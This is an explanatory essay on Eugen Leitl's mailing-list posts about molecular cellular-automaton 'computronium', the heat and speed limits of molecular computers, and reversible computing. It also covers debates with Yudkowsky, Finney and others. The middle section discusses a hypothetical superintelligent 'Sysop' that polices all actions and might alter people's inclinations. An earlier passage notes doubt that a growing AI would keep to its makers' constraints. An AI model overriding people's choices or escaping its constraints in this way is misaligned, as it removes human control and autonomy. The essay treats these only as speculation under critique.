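# Eugen Leitl on molecular nanotechnology, computronium and the physical limits of computing

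## Who Leitl was writing for, and what he meant by computronium

During the 1990s and early 2000s, Eugen Leitl, who signed his early messages "Eugene", wrote emails, chiefly to the Extropians mailing list, about computers whose switches would be single molecules or small clusters of them. In posts from 1997 to 2002 he estimated how fast such computers could run and how much heat they would give off, and described how chemists might build them. He also argued that cheap hardware of this kind would make the arrival of artificial intelligence sudden and give it an advantage over uploads, which are human minds run on a computer by simulating a scanned brain.

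The Extropians were technological optimists, strongly libertarian in the early years, who gathered around the Extropy Institute in California and its magazine. Their mailing list opened in 1991. Its usual subjects were cryonics, life extension, space colonisation, nanotechnology, AI, uploading and cryptography, according to *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics*, in the Turing Church newsletter by Giulio Prisco, a long-time subscriber to the list. Hal Finney, Nick Szabo and Wei Dai, who devised schemes for digital money before Bitcoin, all wrote there. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) counts Max More, Anders Sandberg, Natasha Vita-More and Eliezer Yudkowsky among the most influential participants.

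Leitl argued with several of these people. Leitl (1996), in *Re: Darwinian Extropy*, sent from an address at the Munich universities' computing centre, disagreed with the economist Robin Hanson about what it means to compute something. Leitl (2000), in *Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*, challenged Yudkowsky's hope that a superintelligence could protect the world from runaway nanotechnology. He asked how anyone could guarantee that a mind growing through many orders of magnitude would keep to its makers' constraints.

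The Extropians archive index for August 2000 shows 1,633 messages, more than fifty a day, and Leitl's posts read as quick replies to people who already knew the vocabulary. Finney recalled in 2006 that the original list had been half-secret about its archives and that much early discussion was lost. The old list's public archive starts in 1996 and contains about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors, according to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a LessWrong post that introduces a browsable copy. One useful earlier piece by Leitl survives because he sent it elsewhere, to a group of lists that included one on cellular automata.

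### Molecules, grids and heat

Subscribers had in mind two ways of building at the molecular scale. Eric Drexler, the engineer who made nanotechnology famous in the 1980s, proposed molecular nanotechnology, also called machine-phase chemistry. A mechanical arm holds a reactive molecule, carries it to a chosen spot on a workpiece and lets a bond form there. In principle, such arms could build almost any stable structure, including more arms, so the machines could copy themselves. Drexler's design for a computer built this way, rod logic, replaces transistors with tiny solid rods that slide and block one another.

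Self-assembly doesn't need the arm. Chemists make molecules whose surfaces match, put them in a solution, and let thermal motion bring them together, much as proteins dock or a crystal grows. They have less control over the layout, because the easiest thing to grow this way is a repeating pattern. Leitl doubted the self-copying machines and preferred self-assembly, so he needed a kind of computer that could do useful work as a repeating pattern.

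He found it in the cellular automaton, a grid of identical simple cells that each update based on their own state and their neighbours' states. In *Crystalline Computation*, the physicist Margolus gives a rule short enough to follow by hand. Every cell on a square grid holds a 0 or a 1, and flips only if exactly two of its four neighbours are 1. The grid is coloured like a checkerboard, and the white and black cells take turns updating. A white cell holding 0 whose black neighbours are 1, 0, 1 and 0 becomes 1, because two of them are 1. If the rule is applied to the white cells again, the cell returns to 0, because its black neighbours have not changed. Repeating any step therefore undoes it.

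Rules hardly more complicated than this can imitate the logic circuits of any computer. Leitl (1995), in *CAM, the next wave*, went further and called cellular automata a better way to compute. He argued that a conventional machine has one processor that reads and writes memory a step at a time, whereas every cell in an automaton can change at once. The data a cell needs are next to it, which matters because signals travel at finite speed. Each cell also requires only a few bits and very simple circuitry, which made the design a good candidate for the self-assembling three-dimensional circuitry he expected within "a few decades". He dismissed building a Pentium processor out of molecules as impossible.

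"Better" is too strong as a general claim, as Margolus's own experience shows. His group at MIT built a cellular automaton machine, CAM-8, from ordinary memory chips. For simulating fluids as swarms of particles on a grid, it was about a thousand times as cost-effective as a supercomputer, but hardly anyone adopted it. The particle method suited turbulent flow less well than people had hoped, researchers already had supercomputers with familiar software, and funding for such parallel machines ran out. A cellular automaton is better when the problem is local and uniform. For other problems, the programmer has to work out how to lay the computation out in space, which is no easier when the cells are the size of molecules.

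Heat is the other reason for the interest in rules that can run backwards. An ordinary AND gate puts out 1 only if both inputs are 1. When it puts out 0, three different pairs of inputs could have produced that result, and the output alone does not reveal which. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that this loss of information is what makes heat unavoidable. Erasing one bit releases at least

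E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this Landauer limit comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A machine that erased 10²¹ bits a second would have to shed at least 2.9 watts. In a solid block of molecular switches the heat arises throughout the volume and can leave only through the surface, so the trouble grows with size.

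Reversible computing avoids the energy loss that comes from erasing bits by never erasing them. Scientific American (1985) used the Fredkin gate as an example. The gate has three inputs and three outputs. The first input, the control, passes through unchanged. If it is 0, the other two also pass through unchanged, and if it is 1, they swap places. When the inputs are a control bit c, a second bit a and a constant 0, the third output is 1 exactly when c and a are both 1, so the gate computes AND. Passing all three outputs through an identical gate recovers the inputs.

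The leftover bits accumulate and have to be cleared. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, describes a standard way to do this. The machine runs the computation forward while keeping every intermediate result, copies the answer into a register, then runs everything backward to the starting state, so only the register ever needs erasing. Freitas estimates that a conventional design erases between 0.1 and 1 bit per gate in each cycle, while this method could average less than one bit per ten thousand gates. For Drexler's rod logic, he puts the energy loss during the reversible part at about 0.003 kT per gate-cycle, compared with the minimum of 0.7 kT (ln 2, rounded) that Landauer's formula gives for erasing a bit. These are design calculations for a machine nobody had built, and the saving depends on running slowly, since friction-like losses rise with speed.

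Physics also limits storage. The Bekenstein bound, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, is the most information that a region of given size and energy can hold. For a sphere of radius R and total energy E, it is 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, with its whole mass counted as energy, the formula gives 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. A kilogram of carbon has about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so a memory that stored one bit on every atom, far more than Leitl's molecules would manage, would still fall short of the bound by a factor of 3 × 10¹⁶.

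### A disputed word

That gap separates two meanings of "computronium". In November 1998 a subscriber, Christophe Delriviere, told Leitl that he liked the word, which he took to mean optimised computational matter, and asked whether Leitl had coined it. Leitl (1998) did not say whether he had, and replied only with a passage from *Crystalline Computation*, which was then in press.

In the passage, Margolus predicts that the most powerful general-purpose computers of the distant future will be large crystalline arrays of identical invertible (his term for reversible) elements. Identical parts are easier to control, design, build and test, and the program can handle any irregularity in the problem. With elements of molecular size, a small chunk of "this computronium" would outperform all the world's computers of the day combined. He does not expect these machines to be quantum computers, because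 keeping a large system in superposition is too delicate for everyday work.

Leitl's own use of the term was just as down-to-earth. When another correspondent mentioned computronium alongside neutronium and speculative cosmology, Leitl (2001), in *Re: NEWS: Reuters story on AI*, replied that it was "just some organical muck that computes". He conceded that it was formidable by the standards of the day, but said it was certainly finite.

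The open disagreement came in May 2002, when someone on the list asked for a definition and another subscriber copied Yudkowsky's from an Extropian glossary. He defined computronium as matter transformed into the most efficient computer physics allows. What qualifies depends on the level of technology one assumes. Rod logic is probably too primitive, since its basic parts contain hundreds or thousands of atoms. More likely candidates are three-dimensional quantum cellular automata or exotic substances such as neutronium.

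Leitl (2002), in *RE: Post Singularity Earth*, called this incorrect. He wrote that computronium is a generic term for a number of molecular cellular automaton architectures. It is restricted to "vanilla matter", it need not be optimal, and it is "not a moving target in design space". He traced the concept to Margolus through a 1991 article by Ivan Amato in *Science*, which quotes Margolus on a crystal in which every part takes part in the computation, a lump of "pure computronium". For the best possible kind, which he called "omega-grade", he referred readers to a paper by Michael Frank and Thomas Knight on models of nanocomputers. He therefore accepted optimal computronium as one grade but rejected optimality as the definition. Yudkowsky's wording would probably have excluded the molecular architectures Leitl used the word for, because a cell made of ordinary molecules is also likely to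 need hundreds of atoms.

Leitl was mostly right about the history. The word had appeared in print eighteen months before the article he cited, as the headline of Science News' *Computronium* (1990). But the context of Margolus's work fits Leitl's reading. According to Chen, writing for the American Physical Society, Margolus and his colleague Tommaso Toffoli coined the related phrase "programmable matter" in 1991 to describe CAM-8, a laboratory machine. Yudkowsky's sense also has some basis in Margolus's work. Margolus argued that hardware which shares the locality and reversibility of physics can in principle compute more densely and faster than any other kind. Without the crystal, that claim is close to the glossary's definition.

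Leitl was also wrongly credited with coining the word. *Computronium*, a September 2001 entry in the encyclopedia of the collaborative science-fiction setting Orion's Arm, attributes the "original term" to him, although he had credited Margolus almost three years earlier. The setting's topic list on computing technologies repeats the attribution. Perhaps its contributors had met the word in his posts, but they did not adopt his meaning. The entry covers any matter that supports computation, including the human brain.

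Yudkowsky's sense is the one that spread. Pablo's Effective Altruism Forum entry, *Computronium*, defines it as the arrangement of physical resources optimised for computing. Gildert's *Why "Computronium" is really "Unobtanium"* reports a definition in which the substance approaches the theoretical limit and every atom does useful work. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Computronium* even reads the later meaning back into earlier work. It credits Margolus and Toffoli with establishing a theoretical boundary, which is hard to reconcile with a machine made of memory chips.

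What people can do with the idea of computronium depends on which meaning they choose. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd (2000) calculated the limits of a one-kilogram, one-litre computer. A system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, or about 5 × 10⁵⁰ for one kilogram. Science News' *Going to digital extremes* compared that with roughly 10¹³ for the best chips of the time, and noted that reaching the maximum memory would require converting the computer's mass into energy. Lloyd's figure applies whatever the computer is made of, so it doesn't tell a chemist what material to make.

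Leitl's computronium is an engineering target. A molecular cell has a number of atoms, a switching time, a heat output per step and a possible way to make it chemically, and an estimate of any of these can be wrong. The cells can also work while being far from optimal. His argument about AI requires only a block of mediocre cells, cheap enough to be everywhere.

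## How fast and how hot a molecular computer could run

Leitl made his fullest attempt to put numbers on such a machine in a post of 4 May 1997 about "Jupiter brains", computers on the scale of planets. In *routing in the Low Transcend (a fragment)*, Leitl (1997) asked how much could be achieved with molecular circuits alone, without exotic physics. He called himself notorious for getting his sums wrong and asked readers to report anything that looked bogus. Two of his figures are out by a factor of ten, but neither error changes his conclusions.

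### Bonds, light and clocks

The size of a cell depends on how chemists would make it. Leitl assumed self-assembly, which requires matching surfaces and extra chain to steer the folding, and both take up room. He estimated that this makes a cell at least ten times wider than one a mechanical arm could build, so at least a thousand times fewer cells fit in the same space. He guessed that a cell would measure 0.1 to 1 micrometre per side, which leaves the density uncertain by another factor of a thousand.

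Each cell would compute by raising organic molecules to an excited state and letting them drop back. Faster switching takes a bigger jump in energy, because a photon's energy is Planck's constant times its frequency, and too big a jump breaks the molecule. Leitl thought green and blue light, at roughly 6 × 10¹⁴ hertz and 2.4 electronvolts or more per photon, would break bonds on a large scale, so he put the ceiling at roughly 10¹⁴ switchings a second. He wrote this as 10 terahertz, but 10¹⁴ hertz is 100 terahertz.

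Further on, he raised the ceiling to 10¹⁵ a second, or one petahertz, and gave a range from there down to 1 terahertz, with the slow end more likely. Quantum mechanics supports the fast end as a limit. *Ultimate Theoretical Models of Nanocomputers* (Frank and Knight, 1997) cites a theorem that a system with energy E above its lowest state can change to a distinguishable new state at most 4E/h times a second, where h is Planck's constant. For one electronvolt that is about 10¹⁵ times a second, and a molecule that falls apart at two or three electronvolts can't go much faster. At 1 terahertz it would run a thousand times slower than the limit, about as fast as chlorophyll molecules pass energy to one another, a comparison Leitl made.

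The speed of light then rules out a central clock. Light covers 0.3 millimetres in a picosecond and 0.3 micrometres in a femtosecond. (Leitl's other slip was to give a tenth of a femtosecond for the shorter distance.) Light takes 33 picoseconds to cross a block one centimetre wide even in a vacuum, so at 1 terahertz each tick would reach the far side 33 ticks late. Leitl proposed that each cell act as an oscillator coupled to its neighbours, so that order emerges locally. A signal passed from cell to cell, advancing one 1-micrometre cell per picosecond, would travel at a third of one percent of the speed of light and need 10,000 updates to cross the block. Leitl gave twice that speed, which is right only if he meant the rate at which the affected region widens in both directions.

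Leitl liked lasers as a power source. Dyes throughout the crystal would absorb the light and funnel its energy into a grid of fine metal wires, which would store it briefly and feed the cells. The grid is necessary because molecules absorb photons at random, so a cell's own dye might not absorb one in time. A second pulse might trigger the release of the stored energy. All the energy the lasers put in has to come out as heat.

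### The heat in a cubic centimetre

Leitl expected heat to limit how tightly the switches could sit, but said he could not give even ballpark figures. The following sum is not his, although it uses his cells and speeds. A cubic centimetre holds 10¹² cells of 1 micrometre. Suppose each updates 10¹² times a second and erases one bit per update, at the Landauer minimum for 300 kelvin:

10¹² × 10¹² × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules = 2.9 kilowatts

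That is the power of an electric kettle in the volume of a sugar lump. The minimum rises with temperature. Leitl thought polymers might tolerate about 400 kelvin and a diamond-like solid about 800.

| Cell width | Temperature | Least heat per cubic centimetre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 micrometre | 300 K | 2.9 kW |
| 1 micrometre | 400 K | 3.8 kW |
| 1 micrometre | 800 K | 7.7 kW |
| 0.1 micrometre | 300 K | 2.9 MW |

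His suggestion that diamond-like machines could radiate their heat into space fails at these speeds. A one-centimetre cube at 800 kelvin radiates about 14 watts at best, roughly 550 times less than it would need to. It could stay at that temperature if every cell slowed to about 1.8 gigahertz. At full speed, only a cube less than 20 cells across would survive without coolant plumbing.

Fluid cooling does much better. Drexler designed a branching network of coolant channels which, as Frank and Knight report, should carry at least 10 kilowatts from each square centimetre of a slab up to a centimetre thick. All three 1-micrometre cases fall within that limit, if the materials can accommodate the channels. Leitl wanted similar branching channels, with built-in pumps, for a diamond machine. For the polymer version he imagined coolant seeping through aligned mesopores, which are pores 2 to 50 nanometres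 wide. These are far too narrow. To carry off 3.8 kilowatts while warming by 50 kelvin, water would have to flow at 18 grams a second. If the pores took up a tenth of the cross-section, pushing the water through them would take around a million atmospheres. Channels 20 micrometres wide would need about eight atmospheres, and would lie close enough together to cool even an ordinary plastic. But someone would then have to shape the crystal on a scale far larger than that of its molecules.

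The heat from the 0.1-micrometre cells exceeds Drexler's cooling capacity about 300 times over, and the Landauer minimum understates the heat from all of these machines. Frank points out in *Approaching the Physical Limits of Computing* that thermal noise flips a bit unless the energy separating its two states is many times kT. For large computations he puts the practical minimum near 40 kT, or 1 electronvolt, and ordinary logic dissipates that energy every time it switches. On that basis the 1-micrometre block gives off 160 kilowatts.

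At 1 electronvolt, it would still make about 16 million errors a second. Reducing that to one error a second takes 1.4 electronvolts at room temperature and 1.9 at 400 kelvin, while Leitl's bonds start to break at about 2.4. That leaves only a narrow range of energies in which his switches would be reliable without breaking.

On 31 July 1997 a subscriber asked what effect the Bekenstein bound would have on processors for tiny robots. Leitl (1997) answered that it would have none, because real systems turn to plasma long before they get near it. He loosely called the bound a limit on computation, when it limits storage, but he was right that heat sets a much lower limit. Without cooling, 0.1-micrometre cells running at 1 terahertz would heat up by more than a million degrees a second.

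Heat also shapes the larger machine. Leitl argued that a rigid frame holding many modules in space would eventually fail under tides, vibration and its own gravity, so the modules would have to orbit freely and exchange data by laser. They could then collide, and they would need propellant or solar sails. Because their neighbours would keep changing, he suggested that nodes work out their addresses from their positions, using beacons as a kind of solar-system GPS. He worried that sails would dilute the circuitry. Radiators would dilute it far more, because the coolant's heat has to be radiated into space. At 400 kelvin, each cubic centimetre of 1-micrometre cells needs a panel of about 1.3 square metres radiating from both sides.

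### Whether reversible logic helps

In a parenthetical remark in the 1997 post, Leitl doubted that reversible logic would offer much respite. By October 2000 he seemed to have changed his mind. In a reply to the writer Damien Broderick, he called computronium, by which he meant a three-dimensional reversible cellular automaton, "provably" the ultimate computer that doesn't use quantum bits. He cited the journal version of Frank and Knight's paper as proof.

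Their argument starts from the surface. A machine of width d can shed entropy (the disorder that heat carries away) only at a rate proportional to d². If every operation creates a fixed amount of it, the machine's total speed also grows only as d², however many devices fill the interior. Reversible devices of the kind Frank and Knight consider create less when they run slowly. An operation lasting time t produces entropy b/t, where b is a constant of the technology. A device running at frequency f then produces bf² a second, and there are about d³ devices, so keeping within the surface limit means

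d³ × bf² ∝ d², and therefore f ∝ 1/√d

In a reversible machine, each device's speed f falls as the machine's linear size d grows, but total speed, which scales as d³ × f, still rises as d^(5/2). This is faster than an irreversible machine by a factor of √d.

The gain carries over to a useful class of problems, simulations of an N × N × N grid in which each element interacts with its neighbours. If the machine's width can grow only in proportion to N, an irreversible computer needs time of order N per step and a reversible one needs time of order √N. Leitl's cubic centimetre has N = 10,000, so the reversible computer would be a hundred times faster, ignoring constant factors. If the processors can spread out without limit, the advantage shrinks to a factor of N^(1/12), or about two.

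These results hold for simulations of reversible systems, such as idealised particles, and assume that slowing a device down can reduce its entropy without limit. Frank and Knight said they did not know whether reversible hardware has an advantage for other problems. Converting an ordinary program with one well-known method can turn a one-minute computation into one that takes about a year. The claim that nothing non-quantum could beat their design by more than a constant factor is a conjecture, which they named "the tight Church's thesis" and invited other researchers to evaluate. Their design is also a mesh of reversible processors, which need not be cells of an automaton. So "provably" was wrong for computing in general, though a reversible automaton falls within the class where they showed an advantage.

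Their constants also support Leitl's earlier doubt. Drexler's rod logic produces about 0.07 bits of entropy per operation for every gigahertz of speed. Extrapolated to 1 terahertz, far faster than rods could move, that would be 70 bits per operation, much worse than erasing a single bit. Under Drexler's cooling, a centimetre cube of 0.1-micrometre cells could run at just under 4 gigahertz if each update erased a bit, and at about 7 gigahertz with reversible devices as good as rod logic. This roughly twofold gain is consistent with Leitl's "won't amount to much", and 1-micrometre cells would gain nothing.

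Reversible logic is useful when the devices are small, numerous and slow. Freitas describes a mechanical nanocomputer that processes about 10³² bits a second per cubic metre, a hundred times the rate of Leitl's larger cells. It is cooled by refrigerant flowing through fractal plumbing at near the speed of sound. Erasing every bit it processed would release about 290 kilowatts per cubic centimetre, about thirty times what Frank and Knight say Drexler's plumbing can remove.

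### Reversible chips in 2025 and 2026

About a dozen research programmes have made test chips in ordinary silicon that recycle energy, according to *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026), and nobody knows of a fundamental lower bound on the heat from a reversible gate. The chips use adiabatic switching, which raises and lowers voltages gradually. Moving a charge Q through a resistance R in time t wastes about Q²R/t, so taking twice as long halves the loss. The circuit returns the rest of the energy to a power supply that can use it again.

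The most advanced example comes from Vaire Computing, a London start-up where Frank is now a senior scientist. In an August 2025 test, its Ice River chip used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Frank told the magazine that Ice River was the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-board energy-recycling power supply.

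The saving seems to shrink as the circuit does more. In May, Kahn (2025) had reported that Vaire hoped, based on early component tests, to halve the electricity used for many computations. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors of 1.77 for a bank of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, at 500 megahertz. If those are ratios of ordinary to actual consumption, they mean savings of 44% and 29%. Vaire's technology chief, Hannah Earley, told eeNews Europe that even the adder was deliberately simple, because the team had put most of its effort into the power supply. Vaire's chief executive, Rodolfo Rosini, conceded in Works in Progress that reversible logic needs more complex circuits, which offset part of the saving.

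A 30% cut is also small compared with how far there is still to go. Frank (2020) estimated that the energy of a bit in practical conventional circuits will level off near 1,000 electronvolts, about 56,000 times the Landauer limit at room temperature. Vaire aimed for a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028, according to FirstPrinciples, but in April 2026 Peddie, in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*, still described its silicon as proof of concept. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020* (2020), Frank said the transition might take decades. He estimated that tens of millions of dollars had been spent on the field, compared with trillions on conventional computing.

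Superconductors get much nearer the limit. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, reports a memory bit that operates at −269 °C and uses an estimated five times the minimum energy for that temperature to flip. Refrigeration offsets much of the gain. Even a perfect refrigerator would use about 72 units of energy to move each unit of heat from the bit to a warm room, which brings the total back to five times the room-temperature limit.

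Leitl's choice of architecture looks better than his choice of speed. According to *RENESIS* (2026), a paper on software for designing adiabatic circuits, these circuits trade speed for energy roughly one for one and suit highly repetitive work that keeps the hardware busy. Cellular automata are extremely repetitive. But Ice River runs at 500 megahertz, which is 2,000 times slower than the lowest speed in Leitl's range.

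### What it would cost to police everyone

Yudkowsky had proposed a "Sysop", a superintelligence that would run the hardware on which everyone lived and refuse any action that violated another person's wishes. Leitl thought this despotic. In May 2002, when Yudkowsky demanded numbers, Leitl made a rough estimate to try to show that it would also be wasteful.

Leitl assumed that a mature civilisation uses every atom and every joule, so any resources the Sysop used would come from the citizens. They would live about a million times faster than people do now, and the Sysop would have to judge their actions at that pace. Signals between distant parts of the civilisation would still take minutes or hours, and a one-minute delay would feel like nearly two years to the citizens. The Sysop would therefore have to split into local wardens, probably one for each citizen, and keeping them consistent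 would use up much of the communication traffic. To avoid being outwitted, each warden would need to be considerably smarter than the smartest citizen.

The Sysop must also model the world and work out the consequences of each action before allowing it, because an action can do irreversible harm a second or a year later. Leitl thought the most demanding part would be adjusting citizens' inclinations so that they never wanted to hurt anyone, since each adjustment means comparing several possible futures. He concluded that the Sysop could hardly use much less than 90% of all resources.

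The steps make a large overhead plausible, but they don't establish the 90% figure. With one warden per citizen, 90% means that a warden takes nine times as many resources to run as the person it watches, and the post gives no reason for that ratio. At two to one the share would be 67%, and at a hundred to one it would be 99%.

Yudkowsky replied the same day, mostly disputing Leitl's description of the Sysop. He said its rules would be part of the hardware and not wired into the citizens. The Sysop would seldom need to correct anyone, because it could refuse forbidden requests and recognise most violations as attempts to manipulate someone else's property. It would not need perfect foresight. He called adjusting people's inclinations "pure evil and grossly unnecessary" and said he would count any need for it as a reason to drop the scenario. He added that a millionfold speedup would make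 no difference if everyone sped up together.

Most of the disagreement over how much computation the Sysop would need is about prediction. Checking who owns a piece of matter takes far less computation than simulating what will follow from moving it, so without the simulations, much of the computation Leitl described would be unnecessary. Yudkowsky accepted that some harms would be too subtle for the Sysop to recognise, and said that people who took such risks with their own lives did so at their own peril. He did not answer the point about keeping distant wardens consistent, and he expected the Sysop to be the largest mind in the civilisation by several orders of magnitude.

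He also argued that the 90% hardly mattered. If the solar system could provide 10⁵² bytes, citizens would still have 10⁵¹, which he thought would feel "more like 2% overhead". The exponent falls by about 2%, from 52 to 51, so his argument assumes that each tenfold increase in resources is worth about the same as the one before. That may be fair for a single mind with more memory than it can use, but the number of minds the solar system could hold would still fall by 90%.

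## How he expected molecular hardware to be built

In his October 2000 reply to Damien Broderick, Leitl described a series of machines that would all run cellular automata. The series began with chips that anyone could order at the time and led to a block of molecular cells.

The first was a rack of about 1,000 digital signal processors, chips made for fast, repetitive arithmetic, wired as a 10 × 10 × 10 cube. Each chip would have up to a megabyte of memory, enough for a million one-byte cells, so the whole machine would simulate 10⁹ cells. Leitl expected it to fit in a large tower case, give off 2 to 5 kilowatts and update every cell about 100 times a second. He preferred it to the custom machine of Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who was trying to evolve automaton circuits that could control a small robot. If the evolution failed, the standard chips could still be used for something else.

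Next, a silicon wafer 300 millimetres across would become a single automaton with no central clock. Molecular hardware would follow. Leitl thought even a primitive Langmuir-Blodgett film, a layer one molecule thick that chemists spread on water and lift onto a solid, could shrink the cell to about a micrometre. Filling a volume with such cells would gain another factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

| Machine | Width of a cell | Number of cells |
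|---|---|---|
| 1,000 signal processors | simulated in memory | 10⁹ |
| 300 mm silicon wafer | 10 micrometres | about 7 × 10⁸ |
| Molecular film of the same area | 1 micrometre | about 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| Molecular solid | 1 micrometre | 10⁹ per cubic millimetre |

The wafer figures in the post contain a slip. Leitl gave each cell an area of "~10 um^2", which would put 100,000 cells on a square millimetre and 7 billion on the wafer, but he wrote 10,000 and "almost a billion". Those numbers fit a cell 10 micrometres on a side, with an area of 100 square micrometres. Shrinking that cell to 1 micrometre on a side also gives the factor of 100 he claimed for the film.

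One design can serve all four machines because the work stays local. A chip that simulates a cube 100 cells wide only has to send its neighbours the outermost layer, about 6% of its cells. Adding more chips makes the simulated world bigger without slowing it down, because each chip still has at most six neighbours. In the wafer and the solid, the designer draws one cell and repeats it. A self-assembled layer is bound to contain faults, but in May 2001 Leitl added that such a grid could reconfigure itself around them, so manufacturers could use even crude molecular electronics.

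Speed is harder to carry over. Leitl thought the wafer's cells might change state up to 10¹¹ times a second if the heat could escape. At that rate, the wafer would give off about 340 kilowatts if each update took 30 gates and each gate used 1,000 electronvolts, the level at which Michael Frank expects the energy used by practical silicon gates to stop falling.

### Searching for a rule

The cells also need a rule to follow. In December 1998 a subscriber, Billy Brown, argued that advanced nanotechnology would overwhelm human designers, because a material specified atom by atom requires some 10²² decisions per pound. Leitl (1998), in *Challenge of Design Complexity*, answered that a grid of identical cells avoids this problem. He wrote that "a future me in a few decades" could search the space of possible rules and build the best one, or nearly the best, into molecular circuitry "with comparatively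 little effort". That would leave only details such as power, cooling, and getting data in and out.

Leitl had pointed to Frank and Knight's paper as a description of the hardware, but Brown replied that it was interesting theory with nothing resembling a blueprint. He thought turning it into a machine would be far harder than the Apollo programme. He also thought the space of rules was far too large for any simple-minded search. Evolution needs a way to test thousands of variants with little effort, mutations that sometimes help, and a reliable way to pick the winners. Brown said that chip design offered none of these, since ten thousand randomly altered processors would all fail to work.

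The number of possible rules supports Leitl's view of the search. If a two-state cell's next state depends on its own state and those of four neighbours, there are 32 possible combinations of states and therefore 2³², or about 4 billion, possible rules, which a computer can go through. With six neighbours, as in a solid, there are 2¹²⁸ rules, about 3 × 10³⁸. For the one-byte cells of his rack, the number of rules has more than 10¹⁷ digits.

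But researchers already knew simple rules that can imitate any logic circuit, and any of them would have done for a first machine, so Leitl didn't need the best one. The lack of a blueprint was a more serious problem. At the speeds he wanted, cooling alone requires channels much larger than the molecules, so a designer can't treat cooling as a detail.

### Whether the plan needed Drexler's machines

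Leitl kept changing his mind about Drexler's programme. In July 1997 he wrote that self-copying by machine-phase chemistry "might well be impossible". By December 1998 he was much more hopeful. He predicted that people with good design software would explore the possibilities so thoroughly beforehand that the second assembler ever built would already be highly sophisticated (Leitl 1998).

He took an intermediate position in May 2001, when Curt Adams told the list that nobody had made even a simple nanomachine. Leitl cited nested carbon nanotubes, which slide out like a telescope when a voltage is applied and spring back when it is removed. He said the question was whether mechanically guided reactions were varied enough for a structure to build a copy of itself, and that the answer seemed to be "a tentative yes". He then asked whether anyone needed this, since classical chemistry and biology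 could already provide computronium made of self-assembling molecular electronics.

Adams called even the tentative yes very premature, because chemists could guide only a few reactions this way, and always with large machines. He also pointed out that Leitl had changed the goal, since new computers "won't build houses for everybody on earth". Leitl immediately conceded the first point, saying that his view was a private opinion he wouldn't put in a paper. He added that molecular circuitry was not far away, but "Drextech" was much more difficult. He said little about the houses because he had never promised that nanotechnology would build them. Adams ended by calling the nanotube device the most impressive thing he had yet heard about nanotechnology, but still "ages and ages" from anything that would transform the world.

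### The argument with Finney over Merkle's tools

Three months later Hal Finney defended the Drexler programme with the most specific design he knew, an assembler that makes only stiff hydrocarbons. *A Proposed Metabolism for a Hydrocarbon Assembler* (Merkle, 1997) proposed the assembler and described molecular tools that add or remove hydrogen and carbon atoms at chosen places.

Leitl objected that the rigid rods holding the tools take up room. He noted that several tools have to reach the reaction site at once, and they can come only from above because the workpiece blocks the other side. Finney replied that the rods could be thin, since the reactions need little force, and that speed didn't matter yet. He cared more that the tools could make more of the same tools, which no other published design had shown.

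Leitl answered that force was not the problem. The rods have to be stiff enough that thermal motion doesn't shake the tip off target, and light enough to move quickly. The site also needs sensors, cooling, power cables and ducts for fresh and used molecules. He asked Finney to load several copies of a published manipulator design into a molecular viewer and try to fit them in front of a wall. As for the copying, he said Merkle had drawn isolated reaction sites but never followed a whole deposition cycle "with all the strings attached". Leitl hoped to see papers that followed a whole cycle in the coming decades.

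Leitl said afterwards that he was only restating the "fat fingers" objection of Richard Smalley, a Nobel-winning chemist, but the two objections are not quite the same. In the letters published as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), Smalley argued that a machine would need extra fingers to control every atom taking part in a reaction. Drexler replied that atoms in a molecule stay bonded to their neighbours and need no fingers. That is a fair answer to Smalley, but it doesn't address Leitl's concern about fitting in the rods and cables.

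Leitl himself preferred a kind of printer. A hollow tube would carry small molecules to a head, where a pulse of current would activate them and stick them to a surface. The printer would not place every atom exactly, but he doubted that this was often necessary.

Finney and Leitl also disagreed about when computronium would arrive. Finney thought it would come too late to help solve the problems of construction, because nobody could make it in bulk without solving them all first. Leitl answered that it was "basically round the corner", and that an early flat version might be only 5 to 10 years away. He saw it as a simple material, a molecular crystal of self-assembling cells with no moving parts. Each cell would be about the size of a virus and follow a rule that took a few tens of logic gates to implement.

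A year earlier he had been more cautious. Leitl (2000), in *UCLA Chemists Proceed Toward Molecular Computers*, expected flat molecular memories, which he said were only parts of computers, to take 10 to 15 years. He wrote that a working molecular switch meant little by itself because the bottleneck was getting molecules to assemble into designed circuits. Without that, he wrote, the best switch in the world was "featureless coloured goo in a flask". He mentioned no solution to that problem in his August 2001 posts, yet he now expected the whole flat computer sooner than he had expected its memory.

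### What became of the 5-to-10-year forecast

Nobody had made flat computronium by August 2011, when Leitl's forecast ran out. The week after he made the forecast, Leitl (2001) forwarded IBM's announcement of a logic circuit built along a single carbon nanotube, in *Computronium at last?*. The circuit was one NOT gate, and it still did not provide a way to assemble switches into a machine.

Two later results came closer. According to Nanowerk's *Computing beyond silicon may depend on circuits built molecule by molecule* (2026), researchers demonstrated a 160-kilobit molecular memory in 2007, although its molecules degraded and didn't always switch clearly. By 2011 Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group had laid about 300 organic molecules on gold and run them as a cellular automaton, which simulated heat spreading through a conductor. This was flat computronium in Leitl's sense, but it had only about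 300 cells, while his film would have had tens of billions.

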